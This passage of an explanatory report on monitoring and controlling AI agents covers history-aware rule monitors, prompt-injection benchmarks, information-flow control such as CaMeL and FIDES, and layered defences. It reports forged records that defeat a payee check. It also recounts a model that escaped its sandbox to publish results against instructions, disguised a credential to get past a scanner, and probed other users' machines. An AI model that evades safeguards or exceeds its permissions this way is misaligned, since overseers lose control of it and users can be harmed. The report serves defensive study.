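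The rules performed similarly on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. They flagged 71.8% of the final harmful calls. Kekatos and colleagues checked this result with four monitoring programs, which all raised the same 347 alarms, so a programming error in the monitor is unlikely. But all four used the same list of events, so any mistake the researchers made in converting calls to events would have affected all of them.

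Such mistakes do happen. The researchers' software recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names. One was "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A monitor can therefore apply its rules perfectly and still be wrong because of a small error in step 2.

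### Why the general rules checked only the type of action

The five rules are written to take a run's history into account, but on AgentDojo they worked like a list of risky actions. None of the recorded runs contains an approval, so the exception "unless somebody approved it earlier" never applied. Every payment set off an alarm, whether an attacker caused it or the user asked for it. With all five rules active, 19 of 24 benign banking runs set off an alarm.

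AgentDojo couldn't have recorded approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In tau-bench, where the user stays in the conversation, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations, compared with 0.6% of the STAC attacks. These permissions are ordinary sentences, so somebody would still have to turn "yes, go ahead" into an event that a monitor can use.

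The recorded runs also lack times, so they can't be used to test rules about deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote short logs of their own to demonstrate a rule that allows data to be exported only if the user has consented within the last 24 hours. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. This shows that the language can express such rules, but not how often real agents break them.

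### Requiring a known payee

A rule can use history only if the run contains relevant facts. AgentDojo's banking runs, for example, show whether the payee has appeared in the user's account data. In one example from the study, two runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. The supplier paid in the legitimate run appears in the transaction history, but in the attacked run the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email.

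The researchers' rule raises an alarm when this condition holds for some payee `p`:

`transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)`

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "at some earlier point in the run". The monitor therefore raises an alarm if the agent proposes a transfer to someone who hasn't previously appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. A transfer to a payee mentioned only in the body of an email still raises the alarm.

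| Rule for banking runs with GPT-4o | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Any payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate sum to 65% for the general payment rule and 54% for the payee rule. They would sum to 100% for a check with no useful information, so the payee's history helps, but it leaves a large overlap between attacks and ordinary payments. Ordinary payments sometimes go to new suppliers, and some attacks use known payees or involve no payment.

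The fall in false alarms is less certain than it appears in the table, because the benign set contains only 25 runs and the difference comes from 5 of them. The researchers therefore combined 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms, or about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 points for GPT-4o alone. It could not add any, because it flags only payments that the general rule would also flag.

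A similar rule for email, which flags recipients who don't appear in the user's contacts or calendar, had a smaller effect. Benign alarms fell from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

### Harm that the sequence of actions doesn't show

Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled as safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or disclosed private information, but their sequence of calls looks ordinary.

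Xiao and colleagues' rules found 87% of the unsafe records in the same set, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. They wrote these rules from R-Judge's list of risks, and ContrAgent can also match patterns in text. Formal rules can do much better on R-Judge than the five general ones, at least when their writers know which dangers the test contains. The result doesn't show that the same rules would work on agents with other risks.

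### When an attacker can write to the record

A monitor that uses the run's history is reliable only if that history is true. Some of it comes from documents and messages that an attacker may have written, and this text may mislead the monitor even if it doesn't mislead the model.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this with the payee rule by adding one line to each run that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the user's records. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. The email rule failed in 99% of 203 runs. Both rules relied on how the text looked to determine where a piece of data came from.

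The researchers then changed the rule so that a payee counts as known only if a lookup the agent made returned the name. Ordinary software can check this because it passes the request to the account system and receives the reply. The same forgeries then failed in every run, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs as before.

This is strong evidence against the forgeries in the test, but not against every way of corrupting the record. If an attacker controls the account system or has got an entry into it, a genuine lookup will return false or misleading information. The researchers also propose that a payee should count as trusted only if it was on record before the session began, which would help against entries added during the run. They couldn't test this because the recorded runs lack the necessary data.

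Without an attacker, the original and improved rules gave identical results. An organisation that tests its monitor only on ordinary runs, or on attacks aimed only at the model, wouldn't discover how easy the original version was to deceive.

### Why an approval must name the exact action

The office rule requires a manager's approval but doesn't specify what the manager has approved. Suppose the manager agrees to send a client a one-page summary. The monitor clears its bit and will now let the agent send the whole deal file to a competitor, because its record shows only that the manager has approved.

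Kekatos and colleagues propose that an approval for a payment should apply only to the exact payee and amount, and an approval for an email only to the exact recipient, text and attachments. The monitor stores these details with the approval, compares them with the agent's proposed call, and deletes the approval after the agent uses it. If the agent changes the recipient or adds an attachment, it has to ask for approval again. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers haven't tested it because the recorded runs contain so few approvals.

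Pausing the call, as OpenAI's developer toolkit does, makes this easier because the agent can't substitute a different call after the approval. The organisation still has to make sure the content can't change in the meantime. For example, if an email links to a shared document, somebody could edit the document after the manager has read it.

Approvals also need to belong to a particular agent. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which several agents search a US Food and Drug Administration database of drug labels for side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before using the database, and approval for one instance of an agent didn't carry over to the next. Without the monitor, agents accessed the database without approval 40 times in 15 trials, and with it they never did. The agents requested approval after each refusal and still reached the correct answer in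 all 15 trials. Average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

Narrow approvals lead to more requests, which raises the risk of approval fatigue. An organisation can limit the requests by asking for approval only when an action would otherwise break a rule, as in run B. Emails like the one in run A would then go out without a request.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on limited internal access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model kept working where earlier ones had stopped and asked the user, and it sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions.

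In one evaluation, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model quickly. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the challenge's own instructions, which said to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block any outside connection, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the results. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

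In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one of its actions because the action contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A record of the run would have helped in both cases by showing an hour of attempts to get out of the sandbox in one, and a refused action followed by the same action in a disguised form in the other.

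The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, where it had remembered them less well than in short ones. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false.

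This monitor looks for evasion in general, whereas systems like FORGE or VIGIL apply specific rules. It might therefore detect the disguise that the model used, even though nobody is likely to have written a rule against it. But its judgement offers no guarantee, and an organisation can estimate its reliability only by testing.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The replays also didn't always produce the same behaviour, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

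Not all the examples of missed actions are reassuring. In one, the model connected to other machines running under its user's name, and tried without success to connect to machines belonging to other employees, with no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, and said it was still adjusting the monitor because the first version interrupted users more often than necessary.

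## What can no check on a single run enforce?

A history-aware monitor can apply the office rule because every run either complies with it or breaks it, regardless of what happens in other runs. Some rules can't be checked from a record of one run. Whether an email gives away a secret, for example, can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. Blocking actions also can't make an agent fulfil a duty, such as telling a customer about a data breach.

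### Leaks that don't show in a single run

Suppose the deal file says whether a merger will go ahead, and a client asks for a meeting. One office agent always offers Tuesday. Another offers Tuesday if the merger will go ahead and Thursday if it won't, so a client who knows this rule learns the secret. When the merger is going ahead, both agents read the same file and send the same email, so even a monitor with a perfect record of the run can't tell which agent is leaking.

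Schneider defines a security policy as a condition on the whole set of runs a program can produce. For many policies, including access control, checking each run separately is enough. But a monitor that judges runs one at a time can't exactly enforce a ban on information flowing from x to y, because whether y reveals x in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs.

Blocking can even create a leak. Suppose an agent picks Tuesday or Thursday at random, so the client learns nothing from the day. If a monitor blocks Thursday whenever the merger will go ahead, a client who is offered Thursday can infer that it won't. In Schneider's terms, removing runs can break a ban on information flow, although it never breaks a rule that a monitor can enforce.

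Rules about sets of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider later named hyperproperties, don't all concern secrecy. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) mentions a rule that a program's cryptographic keys must be evenly distributed over all possible keys, which nobody can judge from one key. A bank's rule that its agent must not let an applicant's sex affect loan decisions is similar, because checking it requires comparing each decision with the one the agent would have made about a different applicant.

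Secrecy is usually defined formally as noninterference, which means that changing the secret makes no difference to what outsiders can observe. Language models choose words at random, so for agents the requirement applies to the probability of each observable result. An organisation could test for this by running its agent many times with two versions of the deal file and comparing the emails. This might expose the Tuesday habit, but it tests the agent only in chosen situations and doesn't check a particular email. Proving noninterference is harder still. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents that use tools, notes that proofs that compare pairs of runs need an adequate model of both runs, and that a tool's code may not show how the agent chooses the tool's inputs. It uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it.

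### Stricter rules that a monitor can enforce

According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that rules out such flow. For example, a monitor can block every external email once the agent has read the deal file. The client then receives nothing whether or not the merger will go ahead, but the agent also can't send harmless external emails, such as one about lunch.

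*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent computes its replies from private notes. Every reply is therefore tagged private, and the monitor blocks it. The agent satisfies noninterference only because it never sends anything.

Information-flow designs try to block less by tracking which data each value depends on. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

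1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no untrusted data. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that carries out the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer in a variable that the planning model never reads.
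4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and it tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in a document can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the document. The instruction can still change a value, for instance by making the second model return the attacker's address instead of a colleague's. The tags and the policy in steps 4 and 5 deal with this.

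In run B, a policy on readers would block an email to the client summarizing the deal file, even if the summary paraphrased it, because the summary depends on the file and the client isn't allowed to read the file. The policy would allow an email about lunch, since its text doesn't depend on the file, whereas FORGE would block that email.

FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces, stays closer to the usual agent loop. It labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and the labels follow the data through the run. The steps are roughly these:

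1. A tool returns a result with a label.
2. If the label would restrict what the agent may do next, the software can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name.
3. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, and the conversation keeps its old label.
4. If the model has to read the content, the conversation takes on the stricter label.
5. A policy checks the labels before each sensitive call.

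An agent could therefore move the deal file to another folder and still email clients afterwards, as long as the model never reads the file.

Tags on values don't automatically catch a program that offers Tuesday if the merger will go ahead and Thursday otherwise, because both days are fixed words in the program, not computed from a restricted value. To catch this, the interpreter also has to tag whatever the program does inside a branch that depends on a restricted value, which causes it to block more actions. FIDES enforces what its paper calls explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent copies or computes from a secret but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of action.

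*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further with a machine-checked proof of a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof covers every agent written in the paper's own programming language, including CaMeL-style agents. It does not cover what an outsider might learn from whether a run finishes.

### What information-flow control costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. The FIDES paper describes the drop in tasks completed under FIDES as modest. Tests from 2026 give a more detailed and less favourable picture of the drawbacks.

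Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 22 others, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted under either system. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks. Twelve of these were among the 37 banking and Slack tasks, and none were among the 20 travel tasks. One likely reason is that the rules treat payment details from a file as untrusted, but paying a bill often requires them.

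In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams in which a coordinating agent hands subtasks to specialist agents. They ran 949 attack cases with each model. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
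| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should hold up better against new ones.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL succeeded because its guarantee covers one agent at a time. An agent can include text it treats as untrusted data in the instruction it gives to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness, even if every agent is secure by itself. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the tags on the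 data.

The reduction in completed work was larger. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. The tests ran with all policies on data switched off, so the loss came from making the model write its program before it has read anything. Policies would block some additional tasks.

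### Duties to act

Suppose a rule says that the agent must notify affected customers after a data breach. No unfinished run breaks this rule, just as none breaks the rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the service. Halting the agent can't enforce it, because a halted agent will never notify anyone. Such rules are called liveness properties, which means that whatever has happened so far, the run could still continue in a way that complies.

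One way to check a duty is to examine the agent's plan before it starts. Schneider's limits apply to monitors that observe only the steps taken so far, and he explicitly leaves out tools that analyse all the runs a program could produce. CaMeL's programs make such an analysis possible. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each program into a state machine that includes every branch and loop. A model checker, a tool that tests whether every path through a machine satisfies a formula, then applies rules such as this one for an agent that handles security alerts:

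`AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))`

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule therefore requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it creates. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model can try to repair the program.

The checker caught all seven unsafe plans in the researchers' main test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the test's seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the method works on such rules but doesn't measure how often agents break them. The checker can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. Some rules also depend on facts that don't exist until the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. Of the 28 CaMeL policies the researchers tried to reproduce, the checker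 could fully check only 22 in advance.

A plan that includes the call to resolve a ticket passes the check, but the call may still fail when the program runs. The method also needs a complete plan, which an ordinary agent doesn't have because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

### Deadlines and actions that a monitor can't prevent

A deadline makes it possible to tell when a duty has been broken. If the agent must notify the customer within 24 hours and doesn't, the violation occurs when the 24 hours end, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The rule is therefore a safety property. Schneider makes the same point about rules that limit how long a user may wait for a resource.

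A monitor that can only block or halt still can't enforce the deadline. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explain why by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

| Rule | Action that completes a violation | Can a blocking monitor enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
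| After a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units | A login | Yes, by refusing the login |
| Every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units | A tick of the clock | No |

Just before the final tick, the second rule can still be met, because the delivery might come at any moment. If the delivery hasn't come by the tick, the violation becomes irreparable, and the monitor can't prevent the tick. Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent, so it can't enforce every safety property.

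For the office agent, a monitor on the mail server can block outgoing emails, but it can only observe a manager withdrawing an approval or a colleague relabelling a file. It can therefore enforce a rule against emailing the client after the manager withdraws approval, but blocking alone can't enforce a rule that the agent must remove the client's access to a shared folder within an hour of the withdrawal. The monitor may also be able to observe but not block calls to tools that run on a model provider's servers.

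An organisation can sometimes make a duty a condition of a later action. A monitor can't make the agent notify the customer, but it can block the agent from closing the case until the customer has been notified. Similarly, MENTOR stops an agent from finishing while a booking is outstanding. The agent could still leave the case open forever, so a person has to follow up on old cases.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

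Ligatti and colleagues study a more powerful monitor, which they call an edit automaton. It can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions the program didn't attempt.

One of their examples is a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor stores each action and tells the program that it succeeded, without carrying it out. When the program performs the audit, the monitor carries out all the stored actions in order. If the program never performs the audit, none of the actions takes effect, and a run with no actions complies with the rule. An organisation could handle a batch of payments the same way, releasing them only after the agent has recorded the matching entries in its accounts.

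This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A rule is one of these if an endless run complies exactly when it is in a compliant state infinitely often. Every safety property qualifies, and so do many rules about transactions, which the program breaks during a transaction and satisfies when the transaction is complete.

A monitor that releases an agent's actions only when no duty is outstanding cannot enforce some duties. Suppose an agent must notify every customer whose data has leaked, but a new leak always occurs before it has finished with the previous one. Every customer would eventually be notified, but someone would always be waiting, so the monitor would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for programs that must eventually close every resource they open.

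Agents also take many actions that a monitor can't pretend to carry out. If the agent emails a supplier and needs the reply before it can continue, the monitor has to really send the email and can't take it back. The monitor also can't always insert an action, because it may lack a password or key that the action requires.

Inserting a missing action is often practical when the action is a routine notice. If the agent hasn't sent a breach notice by shortly before the deadline, software with the customer's address and a standard text can send it. The organisation then depends on the agent for this duty only if the notice has to explain what happened and what the customer should do.

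### Duties in rules for agents

Most rule languages for agents can only allow or refuse an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a system whose rule language can also attach obligations to permissions. The language also includes prohibitions, as well as dispensations that release an agent from an obligation.

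In their financial example, an agent is not allowed to make a high-value payment by itself. Treasury approval overrides this prohibition but creates an obligation to report the payment to the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation cancels the obligation if the other party is legally exempt. The rules specify which one takes priority, so the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which they were written.

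When the agent proposes an action, software outside the model looks up the rules and allows or refuses the action. If the permission carries an obligation, the software adds the obligation's text to the tool's result so that the model reads it. The software also records the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

Joshi and colleagues say the software always issues the obligation but can only track whether the agent fulfils it. The agent reads the obligation in a tool result, and agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often disregarded company rules that appeared in tool results. Joshi and colleagues' prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision in preliminary measurements, but they give no figures on how often agents fulfil their obligations.

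Some of these duties don't need tracking. In another example, an agent may install software if it notifies the head of information security. If the organisation requires the notice before the installation, an ordinary monitor can enforce the rule by blocking the installation until the notice has been sent. This doesn't work for reports about what happened during an action, because the agent can only write them afterwards.

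### Hidden steps, late records and vague terms

Even when a rule is enforceable in theory, the monitor may not receive the steps needed to enforce it. For example, it may treat a whole script as a single step, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem.

They suggest running such code in a sandbox that reports each request to the operating system as a separate step. The monitor then has more steps to check, but each one is less informative. At that level, an email may appear only as a connection to a server and some encrypted data. CaMeL avoids the problem by restricting the programming language. Its interpreter runs the program and checks every tool call, but a coding agent that needs ordinary shell commands can't work within those limits.

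Records shared between agents can arrive late. Suppose a bank's advisory agent reads deal data, but the shared record doesn't show this until half a second later. A trading agent that acts in the meantime passes the check on the information barrier. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's software can miss violations in this way when many agents run at once. The software could make each agent wait until the record is up to date, but that slows all of them down. It is also unsettled how much of a sub-agent's history should count against the agent that delegated the task. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing on at least the highest sensitivity of the data and any information barriers involved.

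Other rules use words that don't correspond to any event in the run. AgenticRei can help when the difficulty is classification. If a hospital forbids agents to read protected health information, and its list of categories includes children's cancer records under health records, the software applies the ban to them without a separate rule. But no list of categories can determine whether an agent disclosed an "appropriate" amount to a worried relative.

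An organisation can ask a person or another model to judge such cases, and Kaptein and colleagues note that a monitor can record that judgement as a step in the run. The monitor can then guarantee that the agent sends the message only after a favourable judgement, but not that the judgement is right.

### Combining many rules into one score

Kaptein and colleagues propose that a monitor combine its rules into a single score for each proposed action. If rule j gives the action a violation probability of π_j, the combined score is

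`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) ⋯ (1 − πₙ)`

The paper describes v as the probability that the action violates at least one rule. This is correct if violations of different rules are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose 20 rules each give an email a score of 0.05. The formula gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If all 20 scores reflect the same doubt, such as whether the recipient works for the company, the email breaks either every rule or none, and the true probability is 0.05. If the email can break only one rule, the true probability is the sum of the scores, which is 1. The same scores are compatible with any probability from 0.05 to 1.

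Many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block. The paper lists this as an open problem, but elsewhere says, wrongly, that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of rules. Entering the same rule twice raises a score of 0.05 to almost 0.10. The researchers recommend that organisations first run new rules without blocking anything, to find such effects.

The formula causes trouble only when rules return graduated scores. When every rule returns either 0 or 1, as in most of the paper's examples, a single 1 makes the total 1. But one example rule divides the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read by the top of the scale, and another rises steadily with the number of steps. An agent that has read level 2 data on a 4-level scale and used half its permitted steps would score 0.5 on each rule when it emails an outsider, and 0.75 overall. Neither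 0.5 measures how often such emails break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues call this lack of calibration the central open problem. Solving it requires many runs in which people have marked the real violations.

### Why the final step's score can miss violations

In this framework, an organisation measures risk across all its agents by adding up the score of each task's last step, and it keeps the expected total below a budget. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the last score reflects the whole run because every rule can take earlier steps into account.

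Their own rule against data leaks shows that it may not. The rule returns 0 unless the proposed action sends data outside the organisation:

| Step | Score from the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file with sensitivity 2 out of 4 | 0 |
| The agent emails a client | 0.5 |
| The agent saves a note in its own folder | 0 |

If the monitor lets the email through, this task adds 0 to the total. A hundred such tasks would also add 0, although about 50 of them would contain a violation if the score of 0.5 were accurate. The measure can also overcount violations. When the monitor blocks an action with a score of 1 and ends the task, the paper's definition still makes the final score 1, although the monitor has prevented the violation.

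Adding up every rule's score for every action that goes ahead would solve both problems. If the scores are calibrated, the expected total equals the expected number of violations, whether or not the violations are independent. In the earlier example, 20 rules with scores of 0.05 each add up to one expected violation.

The budget doesn't solve the other problems on the researchers' list. It doesn't determine which tasks to stop when the total gets too high, and an agent's behaviour can still drift over many tasks while each action stays below the threshold for blocking.

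The framework also assumes that agents don't plan around the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. In July, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. Kaptein and colleagues suggest scoring a simulated continuation of the run as well as the next action, but they don't know whether this can work without bringing a language model's randomness into the check.

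## Where is each mechanism enough, and when should they be combined?

An organisation can choose an agent's controls one rule at a time by asking four questions about each rule:

- What does the decision depend on? It may be the type of action, its content, earlier steps, other agents' activity or somebody's judgement.
- How much harm does a violation do, and can the organisation undo it?
- Might someone try to cause a violation?
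- Does the organisation have to prove that the agent complied?

### What the decision depends on

In the table, access control means a plain list of permitted actions, and the guardrail receives only the pending call.

| The rule depends on | Example | Prompting | Access control | Guardrail | Content filter | History-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | The agent never issues refunds | Reduces | Enforces | Enforces | Cannot tell | Enforces |
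| Details of the call | No single refund exceeds $50 | Reduces | Cannot tell | Enforces | Cannot tell | Enforces |
| Exact text | Emails to customers use only approved wording | Reduces | Cannot tell | Enforces | Enforces | Enforces |
| Meaning of the text | Emails contain no abuse | Reduces | Cannot tell | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Earlier steps | The office rule on restricted files | Reduces | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Enforces |
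| Other agents | A trading agent doesn't use deal data that an advisory agent has read | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Enforces |
| Judgement of the whole case | Refunds go only to customers with a plausible explanation | Reduces | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Reduces |
| A duty without a deadline | Every affected customer eventually hears about a data breach | Reduces | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Reduces |

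"Enforces" applies only if every route to the action passes through the check and the check has correct facts. For the rule about other agents, those facts include an up-to-date record shared between the agents.

"Cannot tell" means that the mechanism normally receives the same information in allowed and forbidden cases. It may still enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all email, which an administrator can impose by removing the email tool. A content filter can reduce violations of the office rule if forbidden emails tend to quote the restricted file.

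The monitor does at least as well as any other mechanism in every row, but it has more parts that can fail. Someone has to write its rules and convert tool calls into events. In one test, a pattern meant to recognise approvals also matched the name "Slack". A permission list avoids these risks when it can enforce the rule.

### Harm, attackers and proof

A mechanism that only reduces violations is enough if the organisation can tolerate the rest. If a single violation would cause severe and permanent harm, the organisation needs a mechanism that enforces the rule. If no mechanism can enforce it, as with rules about judgement, the organisation can have a person make the decision or limit the harm a wrong decision can do, for example by capping each refund.

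Attackers look for the cases that a mechanism gets wrong, so its error rate in ordinary work doesn't predict how often it will fail under attack. They can also defeat an exact rule by falsifying the facts it uses. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, a forged entry made an attacker's account look like a known payee. The organisation therefore has to take each fact from a system that the attacker can't write to.

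Prompting is not enough if the organisation has to prove compliance. A saved prompt shows what the agent's instructions were, but not whether it followed them. A check outside the model can record each decision and the facts behind it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

Even an accurate log may not show who caused an action. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's own identity. To expose the attack, the log also has to record where each request came from.

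### Two checks on the same rule

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of forbidden actions, and the software blocks an action if either check flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, when the miss rates are m₁ and m₂,

`both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))`

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each check misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

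Two reviewers built on the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, especially if they read the same text. If that text lacks the fact that makes the action forbidden, adding reviewers doesn't help. A second check helps most when it works differently from the first or receives different information. Anthropic's classifier, for example, doesn't receive tool results, so an instruction injected into those results may mislead the agent but doesn't reach the classifier directly.

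False blocks also accumulate. Two checks that each wrongly block 2% of allowed actions will together block between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. Five independent checks with the same error rate will block almost 10%.

Each added check also has fewer violations left to stop. The table assumes 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them forbidden, and independent checks that each miss 10% of forbidden actions and wrongly block 2% of allowed ones.

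| Check | Further violations stopped | Further allowed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 198 |
| Second | 9 | 194 |
| Third | 0.9 | 190 |

The third check is worthwhile only if one violation does more than about 200 times the harm of one false block. This may be true of leaked deal files, but probably not of small refunds.

An organisation can also run two checks and block an action only if both flag it. This reduces false blocks but lets more violations through. Claude Code's two-stage classifier works like this.

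### Measured results for layered defences

Anthropic's study of permission prompts tested a classifier and human testers on the same commands, so the two layers together can be compared with each one alone. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers blocked 13.6% of the commands overall, so they would have blocked about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. They blocked only 6, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

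The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. An expert who reviewed only a few commands might have added more.

Other tests show larger gains from a second layer. On AgentDojo, almost no attacks succeeded once an agent with a simple defence was also given FORGE's rules about where data came from, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks.

Trajectory Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a second model reviewing its actions. The reviewer stopped about 69% of the injections that the agent failed to resist, if the attempts with and without it were comparable.

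The FORGE and GPT-5.6 Sol tests compare one defence with two, but don't test the second defence alone. They show that adding it helped, but not how often both defences made the same errors.

### Separate checks for separate rules

Layers can also each apply a different rule. Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, because a run can continue only if every monitor allows it. An organisation can therefore break a complicated policy into parts and give each part to the mechanism that suits it. Adding a monitor never causes a violation of another monitor's rule, because it only removes possible runs.

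The guarantee applies to rules that each monitor enforces exactly. It doesn't turn two unreliable classifiers into a reliable one.

Sensible rules can also make a task impossible when they are combined. Suppose one rule forbids closing a refund case before the customer has received an email, and another forbids emailing anyone outside the company after reading payment records. If the agent must read those records to write the email, it can never close the case. Both monitors are working correctly, so the organisation will find the conflict only by testing the rules together on ordinary tasks.

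### A search assistant over public documents

A read-only search assistant needs little beyond access control. If its only tool is search and its credential can read only the public collection, no sequence of permitted actions can leak a private document, change a record, send a message or move money. A history-aware monitor would therefore have little to prevent.

The assistant also shouldn't be able to open arbitrary web addresses. The user's questions may be private, and a web address can include text from them, which the site's owner could then read. The organisation can prevent this by limiting the tool to its own document collection.

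Prompting is enough for topic, tone and citations, because a poor answer usually does little harm and the user can check the sources. If the assistant answers members of the public, the organisation may add a content filter for abusive text. An attacker who can edit one of the documents the assistant reads could still bias an answer, for example towards a particular product. Permissions don't prevent this, because reading the document is part of the task. The assistant should therefore show where each claim came from.

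### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

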